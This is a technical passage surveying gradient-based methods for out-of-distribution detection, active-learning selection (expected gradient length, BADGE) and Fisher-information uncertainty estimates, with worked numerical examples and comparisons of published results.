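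An ordinary softmax loss is meant for targets that add up to 1, so they used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In its usual form, it converts each logit $z_k$ separately into a probability $s_k = 1/(1 + e^{-z_k})$, and its derivative with respect to that logit is $s_k - 1$ when the target is 1. For the Australian question, the three separate probabilities are 0.875, 0.667 and 0.5, and the final-layer gradient norm is 0.41 if the loss averages over the answers. This gradient contains information that the softmax probabilities leave out, because adding the same number to every logit changes the separate probabilities but not the softmax ones.

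Lee and AlRegib recorded a squared norm for each set of weights and biases in the network, instead of using the total norm, and trained a small classifier on these numbers using examples from both the familiar and the unfamiliar collection. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), this classifier picked out pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 99.8%, compared with 88.3% when the highest output probability was used as the detector. Its AUROC fell to 93.2% on another collection of object photographs, while a rival method based on distances between features reached 99.7% after tuning.

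These results don't establish that a large gradient alone shows that an image is unfamiliar, since the classifier was trained on labelled examples of the images it was supposed to detect. When Huang and colleagues repeated the method with random noise in place of those examples, its false-positive rate was 15 points higher than GradNorm's. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm*, from the PyTorch-OOD library of such detectors, warns that a simpler version, which adds up the norms and trains no classifier, tends to have an AUROC of about 0.5 when the familiar and unfamiliar collections are similarly complex.

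### Detection without gradients

Igoe and colleagues asked in 2022 whether such methods work because of the gradients at all. GradNorm's formula contains only the features and the output probabilities, so a program can compute it without differentiating anything. Their own ExGrad score, the probability-weighted average of the norms, has a similar form. For the final layer, with absolute values added up, it is

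$$2 \Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big) \times \Big(\sum_k p_k(1 - p_k)\Big).$$

The second factor is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, summed over the classes. It comes from a single setting of the parameters, so it can't measure epistemic uncertainty, which is how much the probabilities would vary between settings that fit the training data equally well.

They compared gradient scores with gradient-free ones in two groups of tests. The small tests used three collections (handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10), with each collection in turn as the familiar one and the other two as unfamiliar. The large test used ImageNet and the same four outside collections as Huang and colleagues. These are the average AUROCs:

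| Score | Needs a gradient? | Small tests | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | No | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Energy | No | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Distance of the probabilities from uniform | No | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Energy × feature size | No | 0.896 | 0.879 |
| GradNorm | By definition, though the formula avoids it | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| ExGrad | By definition, though the formula avoids it | 0.925 | 0.694 |

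In the small tests, the output probabilities alone did best, although the differences were small compared with the variation between pairs of collections. Multiplying by feature size helped on ImageNet, and energy times feature size beat GradNorm on all four outside collections. A different measure of feature size raised the average to 0.917, but that measure was chosen using the test images, so the figure is probably too high.

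ExGrad's poor result on ImageNet is harder to explain. It may be partly because its two factors work against each other, since familiar images have larger features but less variance. But when Igoe and colleagues reversed the variance term so that both factors should be larger for familiar images, multiplying by feature size still lowered the AUROC, from 0.799 to 0.748. They suggest the large number of classes may be responsible.

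Another of their scores was the norm of the expected score vector, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. That expectation is exactly zero for every input, so the AUROC should be 0.5, but they report 0.74 for the final layer. The program must therefore have measured rounding errors or computed something else, such as the gradient of the entropy.

Igoe and colleagues conclude that GradNorm succeeds because it combines features and probabilities, and that gradients contribute nothing special. For the final layer, this follows from the algebra. They leave open whether gradients contain other useful information that these methods don't extract.

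### Later replies

*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Wang and Ji, 2024) argues on theoretical grounds that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, gradients approach zero on familiar inputs, so a large gradient indicates missing knowledge. The closed form shows that this can't hold for ambiguous inputs. If two answers are equally likely in reality and the model has learned this perfectly, the final-layer gradient still has a norm of 1.41 when the feature length is 2, and more data won't reduce it.

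Their experiments complicate the earlier result. On six of eight pairs of image collections, ExGrad was within two percentage points of a gradient-free score, the distance of the output probabilities from uniform. The other two pairs used a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. On those, ExGrad reached AUROCs of 80.0% and 76.9%, compared with 50.4% and 41.7% for the distance from uniform. So the output probabilities are not always enough. But Wang and Ji did not test the gradient-free version of ExGrad, which multiplies the summed variance by feature size, so their experiments do not show whether the gradient was necessary.

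They also treated a larger GradNorm score as a sign of an unfamiliar image, although Huang and colleagues had found the opposite. As a result, GradNorm's AUROCs ranged from 10.6% to 27.5%. Reversing a ranking turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$, so the 10.7% for CIFAR-100 against house numbers becomes 89.3%. That is higher than the best result they report for that pair, their own method's 88.1%.

Even when GradNorm is used in the right direction, its performance depends heavily on the network. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 detection methods under common conditions. On CIFAR-10, GradNorm's AUROC was 54.9% for images similar to the familiar ones and 57.6% for very different ones, while the highest output probability scored 88.0% and 90.7%. On ImageNet, GradNorm beat the output probability on very different images (90.3% against 85.2%) but not on similar ones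 (73.0% against 76.0%). GradNorm had scored above 91% on CIFAR-10 against both digit collections in Igoe and colleagues' tests, which used other networks.

A newer group of methods discards the norm and uses the gradient's direction. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) averages the gradients of the training images in each class, finds the main directions along which these averages differ, and measures what fraction of a new image's gradient lies along them. Dividing by the gradient's total length removes its size from the score. The method differentiates the network's largest logit, so it needs no loss or stand-in label, but it still needs labelled training images.

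Seleznova and colleagues tested the method on two ImageNet classifiers, one of which had first been trained on a larger collection. On that classifier, the method had the best average AUROC, 82.1%, against 78.8% for a similar method that uses features instead of gradients. On the other, it came third with 90.2%, and the feature method reached 78.7%. Igoe and colleagues' algebra doesn't cover these results, because it concerns only the size of the final layer's gradient. Seleznova and colleagues also prove that every detector does no better than guessing on some kind of unfamiliar input.

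### What earlier layers add

The gradients of earlier layers have a similar structure. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix, and let the backward signal $\delta$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for those weights is $\delta a^{\top}$, and its norm is $\lVert \delta \rVert \, \lVert a \rVert$. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) explains that a program can use this formula to compute the norm for each example without building the full gradient matrix.

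The backward signal in every layer begins as the same vector $p - e_y$:

$$\delta = J^{\top}(p - e_y),$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to that layer's output. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 1, the self-labelled gradient is therefore zero in every layer. At lower confidence, $J$ adds information about how strongly a change in that layer would affect the logits for this particular input.

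We can see the effect one step back from the output. If $w_k$ is the row of $W$ for answer $k$, the backward signal that reaches $h$ is

$$W^{\top}(p - e_y) = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y,$$

the difference between the average row, weighted by probability, and the label's own row. Suppose $h = (1.41, 1.41)$ and the model divides its probability equally between two answers. The final-layer norm is 1.41 whatever the answers are. If their rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the backward signal has a length of 0.71. If they are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.9, 0.1)$, the logits are again equal, but the length is only 0.07. Two spellings of the same name might have similar rows like these. Earlier layers' gradients can therefore be small when the competing answers are similar to the model, even if it is unsure which to choose.

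The minus sign on the label's row also appears in real models. *Backward Lens* (2024) converted GPT-2's gradients into scores for the words in its vocabulary. For one of the two weight matrices in each feed-forward block, the label was among the lowest-scoring words in most gradients.

Adding more layers often made detection worse, although Lee and AlRegib's reasoning about new features implies that the earlier layers should help. Igoe and colleagues tested this reasoning. Fitting a single image to a target doesn't require a network to learn general features, so they added one training image from each class to the loss. To fit all of these together, a network has to tell the classes apart. With this combined loss, the gradient of the final layer had an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.787 for the gradient of the whole network. They took this as evidence that the need for new features doesn't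 explain why gradient methods work.

The result is weaker evidence about whether earlier layers contain useful information. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) found that gradient norms in models that generate images differed by orders of magnitude between layers. If one layer's norm is 100 and another's is 1, the norm of the full gradient is 100.005, and doubling the smaller one raises it only to 100.02. Norms from randomly chosen layers were also not strongly correlated, so the full norm can hide differences that separate measurements would preserve.

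Giving more weight to layers near the output can help. When Wang and Ji did this, the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from house numbers rose from 81.4% to 87.3%. Seleznova and colleagues found that the most useful set of parameters differed between models, so anyone using one of these methods has to choose the layers again for each model.

### Answer length and interactions between tokens

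When an answer has several tokens, a layer's gradient is the sum of one term for each token, $\sum_t \delta_t a_t^{\top}$. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026), a study of very deep image-generating networks, expands the squared norm of this sum exactly:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_t \delta_t a_t^{\top} \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert^2 \lVert a_t \rVert^2 + \sum_{s \neq t} (a_t \cdot a_s)(\delta_t \cdot \delta_s).$$

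The first sum adds up the tokens' separate contributions. The second contains the cross-terms, which are positive when two tokens would push the weights in similar directions and negative when they would push them in opposing ones. If two tokens each have a gradient norm of 1, the norm of their combined gradient is 2 when the gradients point in the same direction, 1.41 when they are orthogonal and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

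For example, suppose the two tokens of the answer "Charles Darwin" have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and the feature length is 2 at each step. If the remaining probability at each step goes to a single alternative, the final-layer norms are 0.57 and 0.28. If the two steps have no candidate words in common, the cross-terms are zero and the total norm is 0.63. In a long answer that keeps returning to the same doubtful word, the cross-terms could instead be large and positive.

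Longer answers therefore tend to have larger gradients even if the model is no less sure of each word. *TAB-PO* (2026), a method for training models to produce structured text, normalizes for length because the outputs in one of its datasets ranged from 35 to 1,140 tokens. Without this correction, the longest outputs would dominate training because they have more tokens.

Dividing by the number of tokens only partly solves the problem. Suppose each token's gradient has a norm of 1 and the gradients are orthogonal. The sum over 4 tokens has a norm of 2, and the sum over 100 tokens has a norm of 10, so after division the norms are 0.5 and 0.1. The longer answer then looks more certain, although the certainty is the same at every token. If the gradients all pointed in the same direction, division would give 1 in both cases. No fixed rule can correct for length in every answer, because the right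 correction depends on the cross-terms.

Averaging also dilutes errors that depend on a single word. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, averaging within each answer gives every token of a short answer a gradient of 0.25 and every token of a longer one 0.14. If a model answers a question with one doubtful name, the norm might be 2, but the averaged norm falls to about 0.04 if the model puts the same name in a 50-token sentence and is nearly certain of all the other words.

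The length of the prompt can also affect the gradient's size. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) studied a simplified attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. The tokens were random vectors with the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair. The expected squared norm of the derivative of the layer's output with respect to one of its weight matrices grows in proportion to $1 + \rho(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. With a correlation of 0.5, going from 10 to 100 tokens makes this squared norm about nine times larger. If the tokens are uncorrelated, length has no effect. So two prompts that ask the same question, one briefly and one with repetitive background material, could produce gradients of different sizes even if the model gave the same answer with the same confidence.

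## Expected gradient length: how much a label would teach

Labels are often the most expensive part of training a model. A hospital might have a million scans but only enough radiologists' time to label a few thousand. In active learning, a program uses the current model to choose which examples people should label next. Usually, people label a small starting set and the program trains a model on it. The program then scores every example in a large unlabelled pool, sends the highest-scoring ones to an annotator, retrains the model with the new labels and repeats. The aim is to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels than random selection would need.

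Settles, Craven and Ray (2008), in *Multiple-Instance Active Learning*, proposed choosing the example whose label would change the model most. The program doesn't know the label yet, so it tries all of them:

1. For each possible label, compute the gradient as if that label were correct, and take its norm.
2. Multiply each norm by the probability that the model gives to the label.
3. Add up the results, and ask a person to label the example with the largest total.

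The total is the expected gradient length:

$$\mathrm{EGL}(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \lVert \nabla_\theta L(y) \rVert.$$

For the question about the capital of Australia, the final-layer total is 1.18. If the model's probabilities are right, this total is proportional to the average size of the first update that a label would cause. The probabilities are wrong here, because the annotator will always answer Canberra. The gradient norm for that label is 2.14, almost twice the estimate.

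The score is circular because the model's own probabilities determine how much each candidate label counts. The correct label is among the candidates, but the score still depends only on the parameters and the question. The circularity ends when a person answers "Canberra", which supplies information the model may not have had. A poor score can waste a query or miss a useful one, but it can't put a false answer into the training data. An error detector that uses the same gradient has no later step in which a person supplies the answer.

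### Comparison with simpler scores

Settles and colleagues tested expected gradient length on pictures and newsgroup posts. Each whole picture already had a label, and the annotator had to say whether a particular segment showed the object. After 100 queries, the method had raised the classifier's average AUROC by 0.095 on the pictures, compared with 0.068 for random selection, and by 0.055 on the posts, compared with 0.008. But a plain uncertainty score, which is highest when the model gives a probability of one half, did about as well, with gains of 0.092 on the pictures and 0.055 on the posts.

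We can see why from the algebra. Their classifier was a logistic model, which gives a single probability $p$ for "yes". With cross-entropy loss, the gradient norm is $(1-p)\lVert h \rVert$ if the label is yes and $p\lVert h \rVert$ if it is no, so

$$\mathrm{EGL} = p(1-p)\lVert h \rVert + (1-p)\,p\,\lVert h \rVert = 2p(1-p)\lVert h \rVert.$$

Their uncertainty score was also $2p(1-p)$, so expected gradient length differs from it only by the factor $\lVert h \rVert$, the length of the feature vector. They trained with squared error, though, which gives roughly $2p^2(1-p)^2\lVert h \rVert$ once the model fits its existing data. This also peaks at $p = 1/2$.

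Huang, Child and colleagues (2016), in *Active Learning for Speech Recognition*, found a clearer advantage. They trained a network on 190 hours of transcribed speech and used it to choose recordings from a pool of another 1,700 hours. A recording has too many possible transcripts to try them all, so they used the 100 to which the model gave the highest probability, and squared the gradient norms before averaging. With 20% of the pool labelled, the word error rate was 11.09% lower, in relative terms, than with random selection. Random selection needed about 40% of the pool to do as well.

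The advantage over other selection methods was smaller and did not last. With 20% of the pool labelled, the character error rate was 9.59% for expected gradient length and about 10.2% for two methods based on the model's confidence. With 40% labelled, the rate was 8.67% for expected gradient length and 8.68% for the better confidence-based method.

They justified the method by arguing that choosing examples with large expected squared gradients increases the Fisher information, which measures how much information the labels carry about the parameters. More information generally means more precise estimates. They relied on *Asymptotic Analysis of Objectives based on Fisher Information in Active Learning* (Sourati, Akcakaya and colleagues, 2016), which assumes that the annotator's labels follow the model's own formula at some "true" setting of the parameters. The speech experiment also used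 the current parameters in place of the true ones. The argument is therefore weakest when the model is badly wrong and most needs labels.

### BADGE and its lower bound

Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, do not average over labels. Their method, BADGE, computes only the final-layer gradient for the model's top answer. They prove that no other label can give a shorter one. The squared norm for label $y$ is

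$$\lVert p - e_y \rVert^2 \lVert h \rVert^2 = \Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + 1 - 2p_y\Big)\lVert h \rVert^2.$$

Only the term $-2p_y$ depends on the label, so the norm is smallest for the label with the highest probability. The final-layer gradient will be at least this long whatever label the annotator gives.

The bound is exact when the top answer is correct. Otherwise, the self-labelled gradient is smaller than the one the true label would produce, and the gap grows with the model's confidence. In the Australian example, the true label's gradient norm is about three times the top answer's when the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.7, and about 57 times when it gives Sydney 0.98.

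The proof doesn't extend to earlier layers, because their gradients also depend on how similar the answers' rows of weights are. Suppose $h = (2, 0)$ and three answers have the rows $(0.14, 2)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The model gives them probabilities of about 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. When each is used as the label, the backward signals at $h$ have lengths of 0.91, 1.10 and 0.11, respectively. The third answer gives the shortest signal even though the first is the most probable.

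BADGE also uses the gradient's direction, because people usually label examples in batches. Taking the 100 longest gradients might select 100 nearly identical pictures, when labeling one would have been enough. Gradients point in different directions when the pictures have different features or when the model splits its probability between different answers. BADGE picks its first example at random, then picks each later one with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already chosen.

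Suppose BADGE has already chosen an example with the gradient $(3, 0)$. A near-copy with the gradient $(3, 0.1)$ has a squared distance of 0.01 from the first, so BADGE will almost never choose it. An example with the gradient $(0, 3)$ has a squared distance of 18. A very confident prediction with the gradient $(0.1, 0)$ has a squared distance of 8.41, so BADGE may choose it. But all very confident predictions have gradients near zero, so after choosing one, BADGE will rarely choose another.

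Ash and colleagues compared BADGE with six other methods in 33 combinations of dataset, network and batch size, and overall it did as well as or better than the others. With batches of 100 or 1,000, however, a method that uses only the gap between the two highest probabilities did equally well. With batches of 10,000, that method did worse than BADGE, which about matched the best methods that select for diversity. This suggests that BADGE's advantage over simple uncertainty scores comes largely from avoiding redundant examples.

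### Gradient-discrepancy selection

*Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (Khosravani and Zilles, May 2026) proposes comparing each candidate with the already labelled data. The method computes the average gradient of the labelled examples, using their true labels, and the gradient of each candidate, using the model's top answer as the label. It then chooses the candidates whose gradients are furthest from the average, on the idea that they would change the model in ways that the existing labels do not.

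How much this differs from ranking by the norm depends on how far training has gone. When a model has fully fitted its labelled data, the average gradient on that data is zero, so the distance from the candidate's gradient to the average is the length of the candidate's gradient. Khosravani and Zilles train for a fixed 30 to 60 passes through the data, so the average may not be exactly zero, but they don't compare their method with the plain norm.

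They tested it on eight collections of text, tables and images, running each experiment five times. It performed about as well as BADGE, and these two lost to other methods least often. Random selection and entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are, lost most often. BADGE did particularly well in the early rounds, when labels were scarce. Selecting a batch of 500 from 25,000 images took 2.44 seconds, compared with 3.07 for BADGE and 1.06 for entropy. It was faster than BADGE partly because it scores each candidate separately, which means a batch can contain redundant examples.

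### The link to information gain

A large update isn't necessarily a useful one. A more direct measure is the expected information gain, the average amount by which a label would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, relate the two by an approximate inequality:

$$2\, I(\theta; y \mid x) \;\lesssim\; \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \lVert \nabla_\theta L(y) \rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

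The constant is the same for every candidate. The derivation takes several steps:

- It treats the plausible parameter settings as a normal distribution around the current ones.
- It replaces the average prediction over those settings with the current model's prediction. Kirsch and Gal warn that this is probably a poor approximation when there is little data, as there usually is in active learning. (It isn't needed if only the final layer can change.)
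- It ignores interactions between parameters.
- It replaces a logarithm with a straight line that lies above it.

The result is only an upper bound, so a long expected gradient doesn't guarantee much information. The bound also ignores how precisely the existing data determine each parameter. For a single parameter, the approximate gain before the last step is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + F/H)$, where $F$ is the expected squared gradient and $H$ is the precision so far. Suppose one example has $F = 4$ for a parameter with $H = 100$, and another has $F = 1$ for a parameter with $H = 1$. Expected gradient length ranks the first example higher, but its gain is only 0.02, compared with 0.35 for the second.

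Kirsch and Gal checked versions that keep this correction on a digit classifier trained with 80 labelled images. The rankings from these versions closely matched those from a separate estimate of information gain, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.96, but the values were unreliable. The check did not include expected gradient length. Kirsch and Gal also note that using only the top answer, as BADGE does, gives a biased estimate of the expected squared gradient. For the Australian question, the final-layer average is 1.84, while the top answer alone gives 0.56.

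*Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares how well such criteria choose training tasks for a group of six language-model agents, some of which give misleading answers. Each method chose 10 tasks from 50. Expected gradient length did worse than two other methods. One uses the determinant of the Fisher information, which accounts for overlap between tasks. The other estimates information gain from an ensemble of different parameter settings, without computing gradients.

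### Examples with noisy labels

Some examples have labels that nobody can predict. If annotators split evenly over whether a blurred photograph shows a dog or a wolf, the expected gradient length stays large even after the model has learned the right probabilities. Each new label would change the parameters, but the updates would cancel on average. The program therefore keeps selecting similar photographs for labeling.

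The information gain does fall as labels accumulate. If each label adds the same amount of precision to a parameter, then after $n$ labels the next one gains about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + 1/n)$, which is 0.35 after one label and 0.005 after 100.

The speech experiment may have run into this problem. The recordings that Huang and colleagues' method ranked high and entropy ranked low were short clips of filler words or of silence with background noise. The researchers could not say whether these clips were useless outliers or valuable training examples. The method still reduced errors overall, so such clips can't have taken up too much of the labelling budget.

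### Confident errors

The opposite problem is that the program may never request labels for examples the model gets wrong. Suppose a pool contains 100 questions like the Australian one, each with a score of 1.18, and 900 that the model answers with a probability of 0.98, each with a score of 0.10. If people can label 100 questions, the program will choose all the uncertain ones, whether 2% or 50% of the confident answers are wrong. Labels for those errors would cause the largest updates, but the score gives the correct answer a weight of only 0.01.

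Retraining can help, because labels for other questions change the shared parameters and may lower the model's confidence in its errors. But this is unlikely if the errors come from a region that the labelled data don't cover. An ensemble doesn't solve the problem either if its members share a mistake. In the multi-agent experiment, the estimated information gain is exactly zero when every member gets a task wrong, even though the program has the correct answers.

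Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call these confident errors "unknown unknowns" and trace them to systematic biases in the training data. The model's confidence doesn't reveal these errors, so their method has a person check some of the confident predictions. It divides the data into groups with similar features and confidence, then samples from all the groups, concentrating on those where the person has found mistakes.

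A simpler precaution is to label some examples at random. *Active learning using region-based sampling* (2023) pairs queries near uncertain points with "background" queries drawn from the whole data distribution. The rarer the errors are, the more labels it takes to find one. Checking confident answers at random takes an average of 10 labels to find an error if 10% of them are wrong, and 1,000 if 0.1% are.

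More labels may not be enough if the input leaves out essential information. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2020) studies models that miss a whole class of examples because their inputs lack the features needed to recognize it. For instance, if two diseases look the same on an X-ray, labelling more X-rays won't teach a model to tell them apart, and doctors would have to add the result of another test.

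## Fisher information: how easily the parameters could change the answer

Squaring the norms in expected gradient length before averaging gives the trace of the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how strongly a model's predictions depend on its parameters.

### The matrix and its trace

For one input $x$, the Fisher information is the average outer product of the score with itself, with answers drawn from the model's own predictions:

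$$F(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)\, (\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x))^{\top}.$$

It has one row and one column for every parameter. Its diagonal entries are average squared derivatives, so their sum, the trace, is the expected squared norm of the self-labelled gradient:

$$\mathrm{tr}\, F(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \lVert \nabla_\theta L(y) \rVert^2.$$

Kirsch and Gal give the closed form for a final softmax layer, which combines $hh^{\top}$ with a small matrix built from the probabilities. For the question about the capital of Australia, the small matrix is

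$$\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.21 & -0.14 & -0.07 \\ -0.14 & 0.16 & -0.02 \\ -0.07 & -0.02 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its diagonal adds up to 0.46. Multiplying by the squared feature length, 4, gives a trace of 1.84. We get the same number by averaging the squared norms for Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne (0.56, 4.56 and 5.36) with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

### Movement, not error

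Suppose a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters turns the prediction $p$ into $p'$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is then approximately

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\top} F(x)\, \Delta.$$

If the change raises only Sydney's logit, by 0.1, the divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.21 \times 0.01$, or 0.001. If it raises all three logits by 0.1, the divergence is zero, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The trace, 1.84, is used to calculate the average divergence over random changes. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the six final-layer weights gives an expected divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 1.84$, or 0.009.

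As with any self-labelled gradient, these calculations do not use the correct answer. The more confident model, which gives Sydney a probability of 0.98, has a trace of 0.16. The same noise would move its prediction less than a tenth as far, although its loss on Canberra is much higher (4.61 against 1.61). A small Fisher information means that small changes to the parameters have little effect on the prediction, which can still be wrong.

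### The empirical Fisher

Many machine-learning papers compute this matrix from the training labels instead of from the model's predictions. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, criticize the practice and the name it usually goes by, the "empirical Fisher". The name suggests an estimate of the Fisher information from samples, but the samples come from the wrong distribution. (Statisticians often use the same name for a matrix that takes its inputs from real data and its labels from the model, which adds to the confusion.)

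For the Australian question, the empirical Fisher has a trace of 4.56, which is the squared norm of the gradient with Canberra as the label. For the more confident model, its trace is 7.76, while the Fisher information has a trace of 0.16. The empirical Fisher reflects the model's error because it is computed with the correct answer. Averaged over real data, it is the matrix $B$ in White's test.

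The Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher matrix agree when some setting of the parameters reproduces the real distribution of labels and there is enough data to find it. For example, suppose a model gives the three candidate answers to each of 1,000 questions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with a feature length of 2. If the first candidate is right 700 times, the second 200 times and the third 100 times, both traces average 1.84. If the counts are 400, 400 and 200, the empirical Fisher trace rises to 3.12 while the Fisher trace stays at 1.84.

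A model can be highly accurate even when its empirical Fisher differs from its Fisher information. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier, to artificial data. When the data met the model's assumptions, the two matrices matched at the best fit and the classifier was 73% accurate. When the data violated those assumptions, accuracy was at least 85%, but the matrices could differ greatly even at the best fit and with many examples. Very flexible networks fail the second condition instead. In regression with squared error, a network that fits every training example perfectly has an empirical Fisher of zero because every residual is zero, while the Fisher information does not contain the residuals and generally stays positive.

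Computing the right matrix takes no more computation than using the training labels. For each input, one can draw a label from the model's predictions and use it in place of the training label, which gives an unbiased estimate. Even so, programmers have used the training labels when re-implementing some well-known methods, including Elastic Weight Consolidation, which helps a network retain old tasks while it learns new ones. Readers should therefore check where the labels came from when an error detector uses "the Fisher", because a detector that used correct labels had access to ground truth.

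### The delta method

The trace treats every small change in the parameters alike, but training data rule out some changes much more firmly than others. The delta method, an old statistical approximation, takes this into account. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained parameters, and suppose that the other settings that fit the data reasonably well scatter around it with covariance $\Sigma$. Near $\theta^*$, the probability of an answer is roughly a straight-line function of the parameters:

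$$p(y \mid x, \theta) \approx p(y \mid x, \theta^*) + g^{\top}(\theta - \theta^*), \qquad g = \nabla_\theta\, p(y \mid x, \theta^*).$$

The first term is a constant and adds no variance, so

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\,p(y \mid x, \theta)\,] \approx g^{\top} \Sigma\, g.$$

This is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The vector $g$ depends only on the question, the chosen answer and the current parameters. The training data determined those parameters, but the strength of the evidence behind them enters only through $\Sigma$. A common approximation, which Kirsch and Gal discuss in detail, takes the inverse of the accumulated curvature:

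$$\Sigma \approx \Big(\Lambda + \sum_i F(x_i)\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the precision assumed before training and each training input $x_i$ adds its own Fisher information.

Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions and has a separate logit parameter for each. The first question has 10 training labels, 7 of them "yes", and the second has 1,000, 700 of them "yes". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on both questions, so $g$ is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ for both. If we ignore $\Lambda$, the variance is 0.476 for the first parameter and 0.00476 for the second.

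| | 10 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of "yes" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Squared gradient norm | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Variance of the prediction | 0.021 | 0.00021 |
| Standard deviation of the prediction | 0.145 | 0.0145 |

The full formula shows a hundredfold difference in how well the evidence supports the two predictions, which the squared gradient norm does not. But the formula still doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct. The variance would be just as small if the 1,000 labels all came from people with the same misconception.

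### Equal variance in every direction

Grünefeld and colleagues simplify the delta method by assuming that every parameter has the same variance and that no two are correlated, so $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The variance of the prediction becomes $\sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$, and they use $\lVert g \rVert^2$ as their estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Their aleatoric estimate is $p(1-p)$. The unknown $\sigma^2$ doesn't affect how questions rank within one model, but it prevents comparisons between models and makes the ratio of the two estimates meaningless.

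The two estimates can be closer than their names suggest. If there are only two possible answers and only the final layer can change,

$$\lVert g \rVert^2 = 2\, \lVert h \rVert^2\, [\,p(1-p)\,]^2.$$

If the feature length were constant, both estimates would rank the questions in the same order. Any separate information must come from the feature length or from earlier layers, which the method includes.

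Their first argument for assuming equal variances is practical. Developers rarely release the training data of large language models, so anyone estimating $\Sigma$ has to use substitute text, which can distort the result. They demonstrated this with small networks on artificial patterns that are symmetric from top to bottom. On a pattern of concentric rings, the average uncertainty should be the same in the top and bottom halves, giving a ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.06 with equal variances, 0.05 with a covariance estimated from only the top half of the data, and 19.1 with one estimated from only the bottom half. On another pattern, the equal-variance ratio was 1.45, so the assumption also produced some asymmetry.

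They repeated the comparison with DistilBERT, a small language model, after training it to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The reference covariance was estimated from posts in four subject areas combined: science, computers, recreation, and politics and religion. Equal variances gave nearly the same ranking of test posts (rank correlation 0.979), while covariances estimated from a single area gave correlations between 0.920 and 0.962. However, the reference covered 15,380 final-layer parameters and used at most a few hundred posts per area. Because it also assumed equal precision before training, it was identical to the equal-variance matrix in most directions, which made close agreement more likely.

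The second argument applies to large networks, where the curvature is high in a few directions and close to zero in nearly all the others. Engineers usually add a constant, called damping, to the diagonal of the curvature matrix before inverting it. In most directions this constant is much larger than the curvature, so the damped inverse is almost proportional to the identity. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large parameters, has a similar effect in Bayesian terms.

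Counting directions can mislead, though, because gradients don't spread evenly across them. The average squared component of the score along an eigenvector of the Fisher information equals that eigenvector's eigenvalue. On inputs like the training data, gradients therefore lie disproportionately in the few high-curvature directions, where the inverse is furthest from the identity. If two directions have curvatures of 99 and 0 and the damping is 1, their variances are 0.01 and 1. A gradient of length 1 has the same norm along either direction, even though the variances differ by a factor of 100.

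### Tests against sampled parameters

On small problems, researchers can measure the variance directly. Grünefeld and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws many parameter settings in proportion to how plausible they are given the training data. They compared how much the prediction varied across these draws with $\lVert g \rVert^2$. The table also gives results for the delta method with a covariance estimated from the curvature.

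| Problem | Rank correlation, squared gradient norm | Rank correlation, estimated covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, alternating quadrants | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, concentric rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Regression, straight line | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression, curve | 0.81 | 0.97 |

On three multiclass problems, the squared norm reached correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the curved regression problem, the largest curvature was about 15,000 times the smallest, and restoring the covariance removed most of the error. Restoring the covariance barely helped on the two-class rings, so the error there probably comes from something both methods share, such as the straight-line approximation.

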